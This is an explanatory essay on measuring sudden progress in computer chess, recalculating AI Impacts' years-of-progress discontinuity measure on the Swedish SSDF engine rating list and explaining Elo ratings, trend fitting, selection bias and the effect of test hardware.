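# Measuring jumps in computer chess ratings as years of progress

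## Chess ratings and the question of sudden progress

A chess engine is a program that chooses chess moves. Hobbyists have tested engines against one another since the 1980s, and they publish the results as Elo ratings, which are set so that the difference between two players' ratings predicts the score between them. The oldest of the major lists came from the Swedish Chess Computer Association (SSDF, its Swedish initials), which ranked engines from 1984 to the end of 2023.

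Researchers who study the future of AI have used the Swedish record to ask whether progress in chess ever came in a sudden jump. They measure a jump by how many years of progress at the earlier pace it equals. The research group AI Impacts applied this measure to the ratings for 1984 to 2018 and found no jump equal to ten or more years of progress.

Many people would have expected a sudden jump in computer chess ratings in May 1997, when IBM's chess machine Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, the reigning world champion, 3½–2½ over six games. No computer had previously won a match against a reigning champion under standard tournament time controls. The press covered the match heavily, and AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* (2020) attributes its prominence to a popular association between chess and general intelligence. But researchers have to estimate Deep Blue's rating from a handful of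 games against humans.

### Why AI researchers looked at chess

Researchers disagree about takeoff, the transition from roughly human-level AI to far more capable AI. Some expect gradual progress, while others expect one system to be far ahead of everything before it, which would leave governments and safety researchers much less time to react. AI Impacts co-founder Katja Grace had gathered chess ratings for *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, a 2013 report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In February 2015, AI Impacts began publishing a wider project on past jumps in technology, and it published the project's chess page in February 2020.

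AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially revised in April 2020) argues that forecasters should base their initial expectations for general AI on how often technologies leap far ahead of trend. If such leaps are rare, a forecaster should begin by doubting that general AI will make one, then adjust for whatever is particular to AI. If they are common, the forecaster should begin with less doubt. The investigation covers 38 trends in about 21 areas, from bridge spans to the speed of messages across the Atlantic. It found a jump worth at least ten years of earlier progress in 20 of the trends, and one worth at least a century in 15. Nuclear weapons, for example, were worth about seven thousand years of earlier progress in energy released per weight of explosive.

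Those numbers are large enough that "rarely" needs some defense. The group chose trends that looked likely to contain jumps, and it treats its counts as a loose upper bound for similar technologies. Many of the jumps also rest on sparse or uneven data. Only ten events produced a jump of 100 years or more that the researchers also judged a clear departure from the past trend.

How common these large, clear jumps are depends on whether one counts trends or data points. About 32% of the trends had at least one, which is the figure to use when asking whether a leap will happen at some point. The chance that the next record-setting system will be a leap relates instead to the share of new data points that qualified, which averaged only 1.4% per trend.

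Only two of the completed case studies, chess and AlexNet, come from AI. AlexNet is the image-recognition program that won a major competition in 2012, and AI Impacts had just two years of earlier competition results to compare it with. Chess has more than thirty years of ratings, so it provides most of the evidence from AI.

Deep Blue's defeat of Garry Kasparov in 1997 could have come as a shock even if chess engines had been improving steadily. If the best engine's rating rises by a similar amount each year, it will eventually pass the human champion's, and newspapers will cover the year that happens far more than the years around it. Whether progress was steady depends on the data, and interpreting the data requires knowing what a rating point measures.

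### What an Elo rating measures

Arpad Elo, a physicist who chaired the rating committee of the United States Chess Federation, developed the system from 1959 onwards. The American federation adopted it in 1960 and the World Chess Federation, FIDE, in 1970. In *The Rating of Chessplayers, Past and Present*, Elo (1978) assumed that a player's performance varies from day to day in a bell curve around an average. He set the standard deviation at 200 rating points, so about two thirds of performances fall within 200 points of the average. The gap between two players' performances then has a standard deviation of about 283 points (200 times the square root of two). A player outperforms an opponent rated 200 points lower about 76% of the time.

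Work on computer chess generally uses a slightly different curve with simpler algebra. If D is one player's rating minus the opponent's, that player's expected score per game is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

where a win counts 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0. FIDE's *Some comments on the Rating system*, from an older edition of its handbook, describes this formula as a close approximation to the official tables. For a gap of 100 points the exponent is −0.25, ten to that power is 0.562, and 1/1.562 is 0.64. The favourite should therefore take 64 points from 100 games, perhaps with 64 wins and 36 losses, perhaps with 28 wins and 72 draws. The formula does not distinguish between the two.

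| Rating gap | Expected score (formula) | Odds | Expected score (Elo's table) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.640 | 1.78 to 1 | 0.64 |
| 200 | 0.760 | 3.16 to 1 | 0.76 |
| 400 | 0.909 | 10 to 1 | 0.92 |
| 500 | 0.947 | 17.8 to 1 | 0.96 |

The odds in the third column are the stronger player's expected share of the points divided by the weaker player's, E/(1−E). With the formula above, this ratio simplifies to 10^(D/400), so every extra 100 points multiplies the odds by 1.78, whether the player climbs from 1600 to 1700 or from 3400 to 3500. The gain in expected score, however, depends on the existing rating gap. An extra 100 points raises the expected score from 50% to 64% against an equal opponent, but only from 91% to 95% against one who was already 400 points weaker.

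Testers also run the formula backwards to turn a match result into a rating gap: D = −400 × log₁₀(1/E − 1). In *Genetic Algorithms for Evolving Computer Chess Programs* (2017), David, van den Herik and colleagues played two versions of their engine against each other for 300 games. The result was 180 to 120, a score of 60%, which converts to a gap of 70 points. Adding such a gap to the opponent's known rating gives a performance rating, the rating that would predict the player's result in that match or event. Elo wanted at least thirty games before he trusted such a figure, and the match between Deep Blue and Kasparov had only six.

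Elo ratings are calculated from game results alone, so they don't measure the quality of moves directly. Elo wrote that performance in a single game is "an abstraction which cannot be measured objectively". Two engines that each gain 100 points have improved their odds against a given opponent by the same factor, but one may have needed a far larger improvement in play to do so.

Draws make this difference especially large among the strongest engines. Berg (2020), in *Statistical Analysis of the Elo Rating System in Chess*, examined nearly 100,000 games between engines rated above 2900 and found that equally rated engines drew between 46% and 84% of their games, with more draws at higher ratings. If an engine draws 84% of its games against a rival and wins the rest, it scores 58%, and the formula puts it only 56 points ahead. Graham Banks, who tests engines for one of the large rating lists,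 gave the same explanation in the TalkChess forum thread *Why is CCRL Outdated when it comes to Stockfish?* (2024): the top engines search so deeply that they seldom beat each other, so their ratings bunch together. A year of small rating gains among modern engines may therefore hide considerable improvement in play.

The formula's errors in real games also run in opposite directions for people and engines. Sonas (2011), in *The Elo rating system*, checked 1.54 million FIDE-rated games played between 2007 and 2010. Favourites rated 240 points above their opponents scored about 76%, compared with the predicted 80%, and he found that multiplying every rating gap by five sixths made the predictions match the results. Berg found the same shortfall among strong human players, but among engines the favourites did better than the formula predicts. The errors are modest, but they suggest that a 100-point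 gap between two engines represents a somewhat larger advantage than the same gap between two people.

### Rating pools and the lists

Elo's scale has no natural zero. He set 2000 as the level of a strong club player because chess players were already used to that number, though he remarked that other numbers would have worked as well. Adding 500 points to every rating would not change any prediction. A rating therefore has meaning only within a pool, a group of players rated by games among themselves. If two pools never meet, a player rated 2700 in one need not be as strong as a player rated 2700 in the other. The two scales can be calibrated only by having some members of each pool play each other, then shifting one scale until the ratings fit the results.

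SSDF has repeatedly lowered its whole rating list, according to Chessprogramming wiki's *SSDF*. It cut 49 points and then another 23 in 1985, made smaller cuts in each of the next three years, took off about 70 in 1989, and removed 100 more in 2000 because the top engines' ratings were too high compared with human ones. The cuts total roughly 280 points. A uniform cut doesn't change the gaps between engines on a list, but it can hide a year's gain if a researcher compares the leader's rating before the cut with the leader's rating after it. Sonas argued in 2003 that SSDF's ratings were still too high.

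A computer chess rating list is the published ranking of one such pool of engines, and volunteers maintain most of these lists. SSDF grew out of a Swedish computer chess magazine, and its testers played at the pace of serious human tournaments, with two hours for the first 40 moves. According to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Engine Rating Lists*, two other large lists date from 2005: the Computer Chess Rating Lists (CCRL), maintained by a group of enthusiasts, and the Chess Engines Grand Tournament (CEGT), founded by Heinz van Kempen. CCRL is still active, and *The latest CCRL update (6th December 2025)* (Banks, 2025) links to its new rankings.

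An engine joins a rating list by playing engines already on it. *The SSDF chess engine rating list, 2023-05* (2023) lists a first rating of 3433 for Wasp 6.5 after 242 games, 55 points above the previously tested version.

Testing conditions affect ratings too. David and colleagues' engine scored 44.5% against the commercial program Junior in 300 games at five minutes a side, and 41% in 100 games at an hour a side. The estimated rating gap grew from 38 points to 63, though with so few games some of the increase could be chance. The rating lists also use different testing conditions. Under CCRL's published rules, testers switch off an engine's own library of opening moves and use a general one, whereas SSDF's testers let Wasp use its own. CCRL's testers also try to avoid pairing engines more than about 400 points apart, because those results carry little information.

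The Swedish list became the usual source for long-run charts because it covers so many years. Our World in Data's *Highest chess rating ever achieved by computers* (2024) takes its figures for 1985 to 2019 from Chess.com, which got them mainly from SSDF, so its chart is not an independent check on AI Impacts' result.

The lists also treat hardware differently. CCRL's testers adjust the thinking time on each computer to match a reference processor, so an engine on a faster machine gets less time. They have changed the reference over the years, but at any one time the engines compete on roughly equal computing power. SSDF kept its tournament pace and moved to faster computers every few years, so a rise at the top of its list can come from a better program, a faster machine, or both.

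## How a jump is converted into years of progress

A gain of 100 points at the top of a rating list could be a normal year's improvement or a decade's worth, depending on how quickly the leading engines had been improving before it. AI Impacts therefore divides each gain by the earlier rate of progress. This converts rating points, tons and degrees into years, so a researcher can compare progress in chess engines with progress in steamships. A data point that arrives ahead of the earlier trend is a discontinuity, and its size is the number of years early it arrived.

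### The calculation

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* describes the procedure as of December 2019. Several people had worked on the case studies since at least 2015, using somewhat different methods, and in 2019 the group tried to make them more consistent.

The researchers first chose a metric, partly based on where they could find clear data. An invention can usually be measured in several ways. For example, a new cotton gin (a machine that pulls the seeds out of cotton) might raise the amount one worker gins in a day, lower the cost of ginning a dollar's worth, or injure fewer workers. The researchers then recorded the best value anyone had achieved by each date. If a source put a value between 10 and 12, they entered 10. If they knew only that an advance came between 2010 and 2015, they entered it at 2015.

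For each data point, the researchers then look at everything before it, decide whether progress had followed a straight line or an exponential curve, and choose the stretch of history that best represents the pace so far. The prior rate is the average yearly progress over that stretch, from its first point to its last. The point under test plays no part in it. The rest is division and subtraction:

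prior rate = (last value − first value) / (years between them)

discontinuity = (new value − last value) / prior rate − (years since the last value)

AI Impacts gives the example of a metric that stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year. A new development takes it to 800. The gain of 200 units equals 100 years of progress at the old rate, and five years have passed, so the discontinuity is 95 years. For an exponential trend, AI Impacts does the same arithmetic with the logarithm of each value, which measures progress as percentage growth.

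AI Impacts calculates the prior rate from only the two end points of the trend, rather than from a line of best fit, on the grounds that the researchers have already picked a stretch over which the average is a reasonable guide. This is simple, but the result is sensitive to the last value before the jump, which affects both the prior rate and the size of the gain. Suppose the 600-unit trend had started at 500 units fifty years earlier. If the last value had been 580 instead of 600, about 3% lower, the prior rate would fall from 2 units a year to 1.6 and the gain would grow from 200 units to 220, so the discontinuity would be 132.5 years instead of 95.

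### Judgment calls

The researchers expect a trend to be linear or exponential unless it is very clearly something else, and they generally don't search for curves that fit better. They tend to treat a series as linear if it doesn't bend upwards and lean towards exponential when they can't tell. They revisit the decision at each new data point but seldom change it.

When progress suddenly speeds up, the researchers usually wait for two surprising gains in a row before treating the faster pace as the new trend. For example, suppose a metric gained 100 units in fifty years and then begins gaining 30 units every year. The first fast year is worth 15 years of progress at the old rate, so it counts as a discontinuity of 14 years. The second counts as about 11 years, because the first has slightly raised the average. From the third year on, 30 units is the expected gain, so they count no discontinuity,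 although progress is fifteen times as fast as it was originally.

In AI Impacts' data, lasting changes of pace often coincided with jumps. *Discontinuous progress in history*, Katja Grace's 2020 summary, counts 15 of 38 trends with a sharp change in growth rate. In 14 of those, at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. Grace calls this a quick observation that someone should check before relying on it.

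A point with fewer than two predecessors can't be tested, because it has no trend to depart from. The researchers also leave out points with very ambiguous values and points where they suspect earlier records are missing, since an apparent jump might then reflect only a gap in the sources. Untested points can still help establish the trend for later ones.

AI Impacts calls a discontinuity substantial if it is at least ten years, moderate if it is between 10 and 100 years, and large if it is at least 100. Size doesn't reflect how good the earlier trend was, so a researcher also judges whether the new point clearly departs from a well-established trend, and calls the discontinuity robust if it does. This judgment doesn't use a statistical test, and it doesn't follow size very closely. Argon flashes, a very bright light source from 1943, were about a thousand years ahead of the earlier trend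 in light intensity, but that trend had only four data points and Grace judged the discontinuity not robust. The Fairey Delta 2, a jet that broke the airspeed record in 1956, was only 19 years ahead, but the earlier trend had about sixty data points and the discontinuity counts as robust.

### Consequences of dividing by past progress

The same gain counts as more years of progress after a slow period than after a fast one, so a large figure can come from slow earlier progress as well as from a large jump. In 1889 the Eiffel Tower beat the previous height record, held by the Washington Monument, by 131 metres, which AI Impacts puts at roughly 10,000 years of progress. In 2009 the Burj Khalifa in Dubai beat the tallest earlier freestanding structure by 277 metres, more than twice as much, but this counts as only about 30 years. The trend before the Eiffel Tower begins with five-metre structures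 in 10,000 BC and averages 1.4 centimetres a year, whereas the record rose by more than four metres a year between 1884 and 1975.

Because the elapsed years are subtracted, a metric can stand still for a century and then make up all the missing progress at once without the jump counting as a discontinuity. In the 600-unit example, a rise to 800 after a hundred years without change is worth 100 years of progress minus 100 elapsed years, or zero, though people alive at the time would find it just as abrupt. The Burj Khalifa's gain was worth about 66 years at the prior rate, but 34 years are subtracted because nobody had broken the record since 1975.

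A jump can't be converted into years of progress if the metric had always been zero before it. The formula divides the size of the jump by the prior rate of progress, which is zero, and an exponential trend can't be fitted because zero has no logarithm. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* describes discontinuities above about ten years as rare on "natural and desirable metrics", but leaves these first jumps out of its count. Researchers can therefore use the measure for progress in an existing ability, but not for the arrival of a new one.

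The spacing of the data can create an apparent jump or hide a real one. If progress doubles from two units a year to four and stays there, yearly data put the first fast year one year ahead of schedule. With one reading per decade, the same change appears as a gain of 40 units, which is worth 20 years of progress at the old rate but took ten, so it counts as a ten-year discontinuity. If the metric instead rises 30 units in one year and then stalls for nine, yearly data give a discontinuity of 14 years. A reading at the end of the decade gives 15 years of progress in ten, a discontinuity of five years, which falls below the threshold.

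Real data sets have both problems. For book production, AI Impacts had one estimate for every 50 or 100 years between 600 and 1800, and it measured five substantial discontinuities, four of them worth more than a century of progress. Grace isn't surprised that a noisy trend with data points a hundred years apart is sometimes a hundred years ahead of the best guess.

Land speed records came much closer together. Progress sped up from 1.8 to 164 miles per hour a year around the time of the first jet-propelled cars, yet no record was more than ten years ahead of the average rate since the first record. When the researchers split the records into several linear trends, they found four discontinuities of 12 to 25 years.

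### Nuclear weapons and the Great Eastern

Both cases below are on AI Impacts' list of robust large discontinuities, but one holds up much better than the other when a different trend is used.

AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* (2014) rates each explosive by how many kilograms of TNT would do the same job as one kilogram of it. Gunpowder, which the data set places in the year 800, rates about 0.5. The strongest explosive before the atomic bomb, hexanitrobenzene, rates 1.85 and enters the data in 1942. The highest rating therefore grew by a little over 0.11% a year for 1,142 years. Fat Man, the bomb that the United States dropped on Nagasaki in 1945, rates about 4,500, or about 2,400 times as much as hexanitrobenzene. At the earlier rate of growth, that increase would take about 6,800 years, which is rounded to about seven thousand.

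Because only the end points matter, the researchers could skip many improvements between 800 and 1942 without changing the result. They also tried an exponential trend without the gunpowder point and still got more than three thousand years. A straight line from gunpowder to hexanitrobenzene would give about 3.8 million years. These estimates differ so much that none of them means much as a number of years, but they all put the bomb far outside the earlier trend.

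Changing the metric makes more difference. Building one more bomb of Fat Man's type cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent in 2014 dollars, compared with about $10,400 for TNT itself and $5,600 for ammonium nitrate, another common explosive. Spreading the cost of the whole Manhattan Project over the first nine bombs raises their figure to about $111,000. The comparison is rough, partly because the conventional prices cover only the explosive material, and the researchers found no long price series from which to calculate a discontinuity. From the prices they did find, it's unclear whether the bomb was any progress in explosive power per dollar.

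The other case is the *Great Eastern*, the enormous iron passenger ship that the engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel launched in 1858. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size* (2019) had no long series covering all ships, so it compared her with the Royal Navy's largest class of warship. The navy's record is some guide to the record for all ships, which can never be lower. In 1855 the largest ship in the world was only about 4% bigger than the largest of these warships. Since the two records were nearly level, the record for all ships can't have been climbing much faster than the navy's up to then.

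The navy's record rose from 1,522 tons in 1637 to 3,853 tons in 1855, or about 0.43% a year, by an old measure of cargo capacity based on a ship's length and width. The *Great Eastern* measured 22,990 tons, six times the navy's record. Sixfold growth at 0.43% a year takes 419 years, and subtracting the three years since 1855 leaves a discontinuity of 416 years. By displacement, the weight of water a ship pushes aside, the discontinuity is 407 years.

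Naval tonnage had been growing faster than exponentially. The researchers noticed that one divided by the cube of the tonnage fell in nearly a straight line, which makes the tonnage curve a hyperbola. The curve reaches infinite tonnage in about 1869, so it predicts a ship of any size by then, and no ship launched in 1858 can be more than about eleven years ahead of it. The *Great Eastern* comes out 11 years ahead by tonnage and 13 by displacement. The tonnage record for warships contains eleven moderate discontinuities when measured against the usual linear and exponential trends, the largest being 77 years for HMS *Warrior* in 1860, but none when measured against the hyperbola.

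AI Impacts keeps the exponential figures in its tally. There is some reason for this. The hyperbola predicted infinitely large ships in 1869, so it must have failed by then, and critics can often find a curve after the event that smooths a jump away. But the hyperbola did fit the navy's earlier ships, and someone extrapolating it in 1857 would have been much less surprised by a giant ship. I would trust either number of years less than the statement that the ship was far bigger than anything else afloat.

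AI Impacts' figure of 416 years is how long the old pace would have taken to produce the *Great Eastern*. Shipbuilders actually caught up much sooner, and by then ships were growing much faster. Nuño Sempere's *Discontinuous progress in technological trends*, an independent check using the length of passenger ships, found that the *Great Eastern* kept its record for 41 years, until someone built a longer ship in 1899.

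Sempere also examined the record time for travelling around the world. He calculated each discontinuity twice, once assuming that the record falls by a fixed amount of time each year and once assuming that it falls by a fixed percentage.

| Advance in circumnavigation | Steady amount per year | Steady percentage per year |
|---|---|---|
| Successors to the first two explorers, 1586 | 203 years | 240 years |
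| Liners and trains, 1870 | 740 years | 1,986 years |
| Aircraft, 1931 | 11 years | 40.5 years |
| Yuri Gagarin's spaceflight, 1961 | 1 year | 27.5 years |

Gagarin cut 31 hours from a record that had been falling by 6.1 hours a year. That is about five years of progress in roughly four years, so on the first assumption the first human spaceflight was almost exactly on schedule. Sempere points out that the same straight line would eventually predict negative travel times. Elo ratings resemble the percentage version because equal steps in rating multiply the odds of winning by equal factors, so a straight line through chess ratings is an exponential trend in those odds.

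### Totals and selection bias

AI Impacts also counted the individual discontinuities in its 38 trends. The Swedish chess ratings contributed none.

| | All substantial | Large | Robust | Robust and large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discontinuities | 88 | 39 | 20 | 14 |
| Trends with at least one | 20 | 15 | 16 | 12 |

One event can produce a discontinuity in several trends. The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, set records for both carrying passengers and delivering a military payload. The 88 discontinuities came from 63 events, and the 14 large, robust ones came from ten. Grace considers the number of events more informative than the number of discontinuities, because anyone can define as many similar trends as they like. She expected that further checking might change the list of ten events by one or two, and would have been surprised by a change of more than three.

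More than three quarters of the discontinuities were not robust. Uncertainty about the shape of a trend seems to account for some of them. Ten trends looked linear at some times and exponential at others, and all ten contained a discontinuity. The 20 trends that kept the same shape were about half as likely to contain one.

AI Impacts preferred trends that looked likely to contain jumps, which pushes the counts up further. It collected around ninety suggestions by asking on Facebook and Quora, offering a bounty on its website, and searching for images of graphs with abrupt changes. It had not yet fully investigated about fifty of the suggestions when it described its methods. It wanted to learn how easily it could find large discontinuities and in what circumstances they arise.

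Sempere's *a prior for technological discontinuities* describes the filter in more detail. Someone has to notice a technology, think it might be discontinuous, and find after a quick look that it seems worth pursuing. The data must then show more than ten years of unexpected progress, and finally a jump that is large and not very sensitive to method. In his own list of 50 technologies, Sempere found 12 with "big" discontinuities. He guessed that a third of those, or four of the 50 (8%), would pass AI Impacts' test for large and robust discontinuities, and suspected that even this was too high. The corresponding share of AI Impacts' trends is 32%.

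The kind of metric also matters. AI Impacts classed 16 of its trends as product features, which are good to have but are not the product's main purpose, such as a ship's size. These 16 trends contained 73 of the 88 discontinuities. Another six trends measured roughly what a product is for, such as the cotton one person can gin in a day, and contained only two discontinuities. A chess engine exists to win games, so its rating is more like these six.

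## The Swedish rating list, 1984 to 2018

AI Impacts applied the measure to the rating of the best engine on SSDF's list at the end of each year from 1984 to 2018. The researchers copied the ratings from a Wikipedia table, which they said they had not verified, and assumed that progress in Elo followed a straight line. They found no discontinuity of ten years or more. The largest was four years, in 2008.

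The table below gives the year-end ratings and repeats the calculation. The prior rate is measured from 1984 to the record before the one being tested. A negative result means the new record came later than the prior rate predicted.

| Year | Leading engine | Rating | Prior rate (points a year) | Discontinuity (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1984 | Novag Super Constellation | 1631 | | |
| 1985 | Mephisto Amsterdam | 1827 | | |
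| 1986 | Mephisto Amsterdam | 1827 | | no new record |
| 1987 | Mephisto Dallas | 1923 | 196.0 | −1.5 |
| 1988 | Mephisto MM 4 | 1993 | 97.3 | −0.3 |
| 1989 | Mephisto Portorose | 2027 | 90.5 | −0.6 |
| 1990 | Mephisto Portorose (faster processor) | 2138 | 79.2 | 0.4 |
| 1991 | Mephisto Vancouver | 2127 | | no new record |
| 1992 | Chess Machine Schröder 3.0 | 2174 | 84.5 | −1.6 |
| 1993 | Mephisto Genius 2.0 | 2235 | 67.9 | −0.1 |
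| 1995 | MChess Pro 5.0 | 2306 | 67.1 | −0.9 |
| 1996 | Rebel 8.0 | 2337 | 61.4 | −0.5 |
| 1997 | HIARCS 6.0 | 2418 | 58.8 | 0.4 |
| 1998 | Fritz 5.0 | 2460 | 60.5 | −0.3 |
| 1999 | Chess Tiger 12.0 | 2594 | 59.2 | 1.3 |
| 2000 | Fritz 6.0 | 2607 | 64.2 | −0.8 |
| 2001 | Chess Tiger 14.0 | 2709 | 61.0 | 0.7 |
| 2002 | Deep Fritz 7.0 | 2759 | 63.4 | −0.2 |
| 2003 | Shredder 7.04 | 2791 | 62.7 | −0.5 |
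| 2004 | Shredder 8.0 | 2800 | 61.1 | −0.9 |
| 2005 | Shredder 9.0 | 2808 | 58.5 | −0.9 |
| 2006 | Rybka 1.2 | 2902 | 56.0 | 0.7 |
| 2007 | Rybka 2.3.1 | 2935 | 57.8 | −0.4 |
| 2008 | Deep Rybka 3 | 3238 | 56.7 | 4.3 |
| 2009 | Deep Rybka 3 | 3232 | | no new record |
| 2010 | Deep Rybka 3 | 3227 | | no new record |
| 2011 | Deep Rybka 4 | 3216 | | no new record |
| 2012 | Deep Rybka 4 | 3221 | | no new record |
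| 2013 | Komodo 5.1 | 3241 | 67.0 | −5.0 |
| 2014 | Komodo 7.0 | 3295 | 55.5 | 0.0 |
| 2015 | Stockfish 6 | 3334 | 55.5 | −0.3 |
| 2016 | Komodo 9.1 | 3366 | 54.9 | −0.4 |
| 2017 | Komodo 11.01 | 3406 | 54.2 | −0.3 |
| 2018 | Stockfish 9 | 3502 | 53.8 | 0.8 |

The series has no rating for 1994, and the 1985 rating has only one predecessor, so there is no trend to test it against.

For 1997, the year of Deep Blue's victory, the earlier record is Rebel 8.0's rating of 2337 from 1996:

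prior rate = (2337 − 1631) / 12 = 58.8 points a year

discontinuity = (2418 − 2337) / 58.8 − 1 = 0.4 years

HIARCS 6.0 was therefore about five months ahead of schedule. The same steps for 1999, the second-best year in the series, give:

prior rate = (2460 − 1631) / 14 = 59.2 points a year

discontinuity = (2594 − 2460) / 59.2 − 1 = 1.3 years

In 2005 the leader gained only 8 points when 58.5 a year was normal, so the result is 8 / 58.5 − 1, or −0.9 years. Only the 2008 record in the series is at least a year and a half early.

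### How large a gain would have counted

The size of a discontinuity is the year's gain minus one year of normal progress, so a ten-year discontinuity needs eleven years of progress in a single year, or 550 points at a round 50 points a year. A 100-year discontinuity needs 101 years of progress, or 5,050 points, which is more than Stockfish 9's entire rating of 3502 at the end of 2018. The zero of the Elo scale is arbitrary, though, so the odds are a better guide than the comparison with Stockfish's rating. By the standard formula, an engine 550 points ahead is expected to score 96%, and one 5,050 points ahead is favoured by about four trillion to one.

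Ratings actually rose a little faster than 50 points a year before 1997, which raises the thresholds to about 650 and 5,940 points. HIARCS 6.0 gained 81 points, an eighth of what a ten-year discontinuity required. An engine that reached the ten-year threshold would have scored almost 98% against the previous year's leader.

Faster computers can't plausibly produce a 100-year gain either. In an FAQ from about 1995, SSDF estimated that doubling an engine's speed adds about 70 points. On that estimate, a ten-year discontinuity in 1997 would have required a computer about 600 times as fast as the previous leader's. A 100-year discontinuity would have required 85 doublings, or a computer more than 10²⁵ times as fast.

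SSDF's testing could hardly have registered such an engine even if someone had built it. Its rating program uses an engine's score and the average rating of its opponents, and an engine that wins every game has no finite rating. A new engine that won 639 of 640 games and drew the other would be rated about 1,240 points above its average opponent. *The SSDF Chess Engine Rating List, 2019-02* (Sandin and Haworth, 2019) reports that Stockfish 9 played 642 games against opponents whose average rating, 3308, was 148 points below that of the second-best engine. Against a similar field, the new engine would be rated roughly 1,100 points above its nearest rival, a discontinuity of about 19 years at the 2018 pace.

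Much of this is because the chess record is short. If N years of history precede the last record and the new one comes a year later, a 100-year discontinuity needs a gain of 101/N times all the progress so far. In 1997 that was more than eight times everything engines had gained since 1984. The explosives data, by contrast, included 1,142 years of slow progress, so in 1945 an explosive only about an eighth stronger than hexanitrobenzene would have counted as a large discontinuity.

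The absence of a large discontinuity from the chess ratings is almost no evidence about whether AI progress is smooth, because no realistic engine could have produced one. The absence of a ten-year discontinuity is better evidence, but even an engine that gained 300 points in a year and scored 85% against the old leader would fall well short of producing one. Taking chess out of AI Impacts' tally of large, robust discontinuities would change little, leaving 12 trends out of 37, or 32%.

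### Checking the ratings

SSDF's own lists provide a check on the figures that AI Impacts left unverified. For the leaders from 1989 to 2000, the ratings in the February 2019 list in Sandin and Haworth are all within six points of the table above. For later years, ChessBase's *Fritz comes second, just behind Deep Fritz* (2003) puts the leader at 2755 in January 2003, compared with 2759 in the table for the end of 2002. ChessUSA's *SSDF COMMENTS* gives Shredder 9.0 a rating of 2821 after 704 games, compared with 2808 in the table. SSDF warned readers not to attach significance to differences of 10 to 20 points.

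The table evidently uses ratings from after SSDF's 100-point cut in 2000 even for the early years, so the cut doesn't distort the trend. Mixing ratings from before and after it could have caused a larger error. Laight (1999), in the forum post *Chess Tiger - Is It Really 2696 ELO?*, quotes the program's rating at the time, and the table has it about 100 points lower, at 2594. Pribut (1995), in *rec.games.chess.computer FAQ*, reproduces SSDF's list of April 1995, which rates Mephisto Genius 2.0 at 2342 and Mephisto Amsterdam at 1926, compared with 2235 and 1827 in the table.

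Year-end sampling doesn't affect the verdict much either. The leader's rating can only fall when SSDF re-estimates it or lowers the scale, so a single release can't have added much more than the whole year's gain. Annual data can therefore understate a jump by at most the one year that the formula subtracts. If the entire 2008 gain had come in a single day, it would have counted as 5.3 years of progress instead of 4.3.

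Every rating also has a margin of error, which depends mostly on the number of games. SSDF publishes 95% margins. It once rated the chess computer Mephisto Polgar 2057 ± 57 after 94 games, but 1973 after 1,693 games. For 1997, the February 2019 list has Rebel 8 at 2340 ± 18 and HIARCS 6 at 2422 ± 24. If the two errors are independent, the gain was between about 50 and 110 points and the discontinuity between −0.1 and 0.9 years, so rating error could not plausibly bring the discontinuity to ten years.

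Ratings at the top of the list tend to be too high, because an engine is more likely to lead when it has been lucky. SSDF denied that new engines start too high. In early 1994 it checked 28 recent programs and found that half had gained points and half had lost them. But most of the programs that lost points had high ratings, which SSDF attributed to pure chance. This is the pattern one would expect if some of the top ratings were lucky. In April 1995 the three leading entries were Genius 3.0, MChess Pro 4.0 and Hiarcs 3.0, each with between 114 and 226 games. By 2019 they had lost 126, 162 and 116 points, all more than the general cut of 100.

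### New test computers

SSDF's test hardware changed over time, though AI Impacts describes it as standard. *The SSDF rating list, 2019-07* (Sandin and Haworth, 2019) lists six hardware levels, from a 90 MHz Pentium to an eight-core AMD Ryzen. Volunteers ran the tests at home on their own computers, so SSDF couldn't move everyone to new hardware at once. In 1993 and 1994, about half of the PC testers had a slower 486 processor and half had a faster one. SSDF decided to test the strongest programs on the faster machines, which it estimated added 35 to 40 rating points.

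From 1996 to 2018, the leader moved to a newer test computer in five years: 1997, 1999, 2001, 2008 and 2017. Those five years account for 660 of the 1,196 points gained, an average of 132 points each, compared with 30 in the other 18 years. Without 2008, the other four years still averaged 89.

SSDF often tested the same program on the old and new computers, which gives a rough idea of how much of each gain came from the hardware. The next table omits 2008, which the following section covers. The comparisons use the February 2019 ratings.

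| Year | New test computer | Leader's gain over the previous year | Same program, new computer minus old |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | Pentium 200 MHz | 81 | HIARCS 6: 85 |
| 1999 | AMD K6-2 450 MHz | 134 | Fritz 5.32: 57 |
| 2001 | AMD Athlon 1200 MHz | 102 | Chess Tiger 14: 76 |
| 2017 | AMD Ryzen 3.6 GHz | 40 | Komodo 11.01: 64 |

The 1997 gain came entirely from the new computer. On the old 90 MHz Pentium, HIARCS 6 was rated 2337, three points below the program it replaced at the top. Going from 90 to 200 MHz is a little more than one doubling of clock speed. At SSDF's estimate of 70 points per doubling, that would add about 81 points. In 2017, Komodo 11.01 wasn't ahead of its predecessor on the old computer either.

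Progress in the programs alone was therefore slower than the average of 55 points a year for the whole series. Writing as SSDF's chairman, Karlsson (2002) reported in *Fritz tops the computer lists again* that several programs had gained 50 to 100 points in almost three years on the same hardware. That is roughly 17 to 35 points a year, close to the average of 30 for years without a new computer.

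SSDF upgraded its hardware only occasionally, so each upgrade added several years of hardware progress at once and the list exaggerates sudden gains. It still contains no ten-year discontinuity. A researcher interested only in software, however, should divide by the slower software rate of 30 points a year. A gain of 330 points in one year would then be enough for a ten-year discontinuity, instead of the 600 or so needed on the combined hardware and software trend.

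### Calibration against people

SSDF connected its list to the human scale by playing several hundred games between computers and people in serious tournaments and setting the overall level from the results. It believed that a computer would end up close to its listed rating if it played enough games against Swedish humans. It admitted that such games were becoming harder to arrange as programs improved.

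By the end of 1999, SSDF's ratings looked too high. Laight pointed out that only 11 people in the world had a higher FIDE rating than Chess Tiger's 2696. SSDF then lowered its ratings by 100 points. Shortly before the cut, Tomic (2000) argued in *How Should SSDF Recalibrate* that a cut would not fix the real problem. Engines share strengths, such as short-range tactics, and weaknesses, such as strategy. He thought this exaggerated the rating gaps between them, so that the best programs were rated too high on a human scale and the worst too low.

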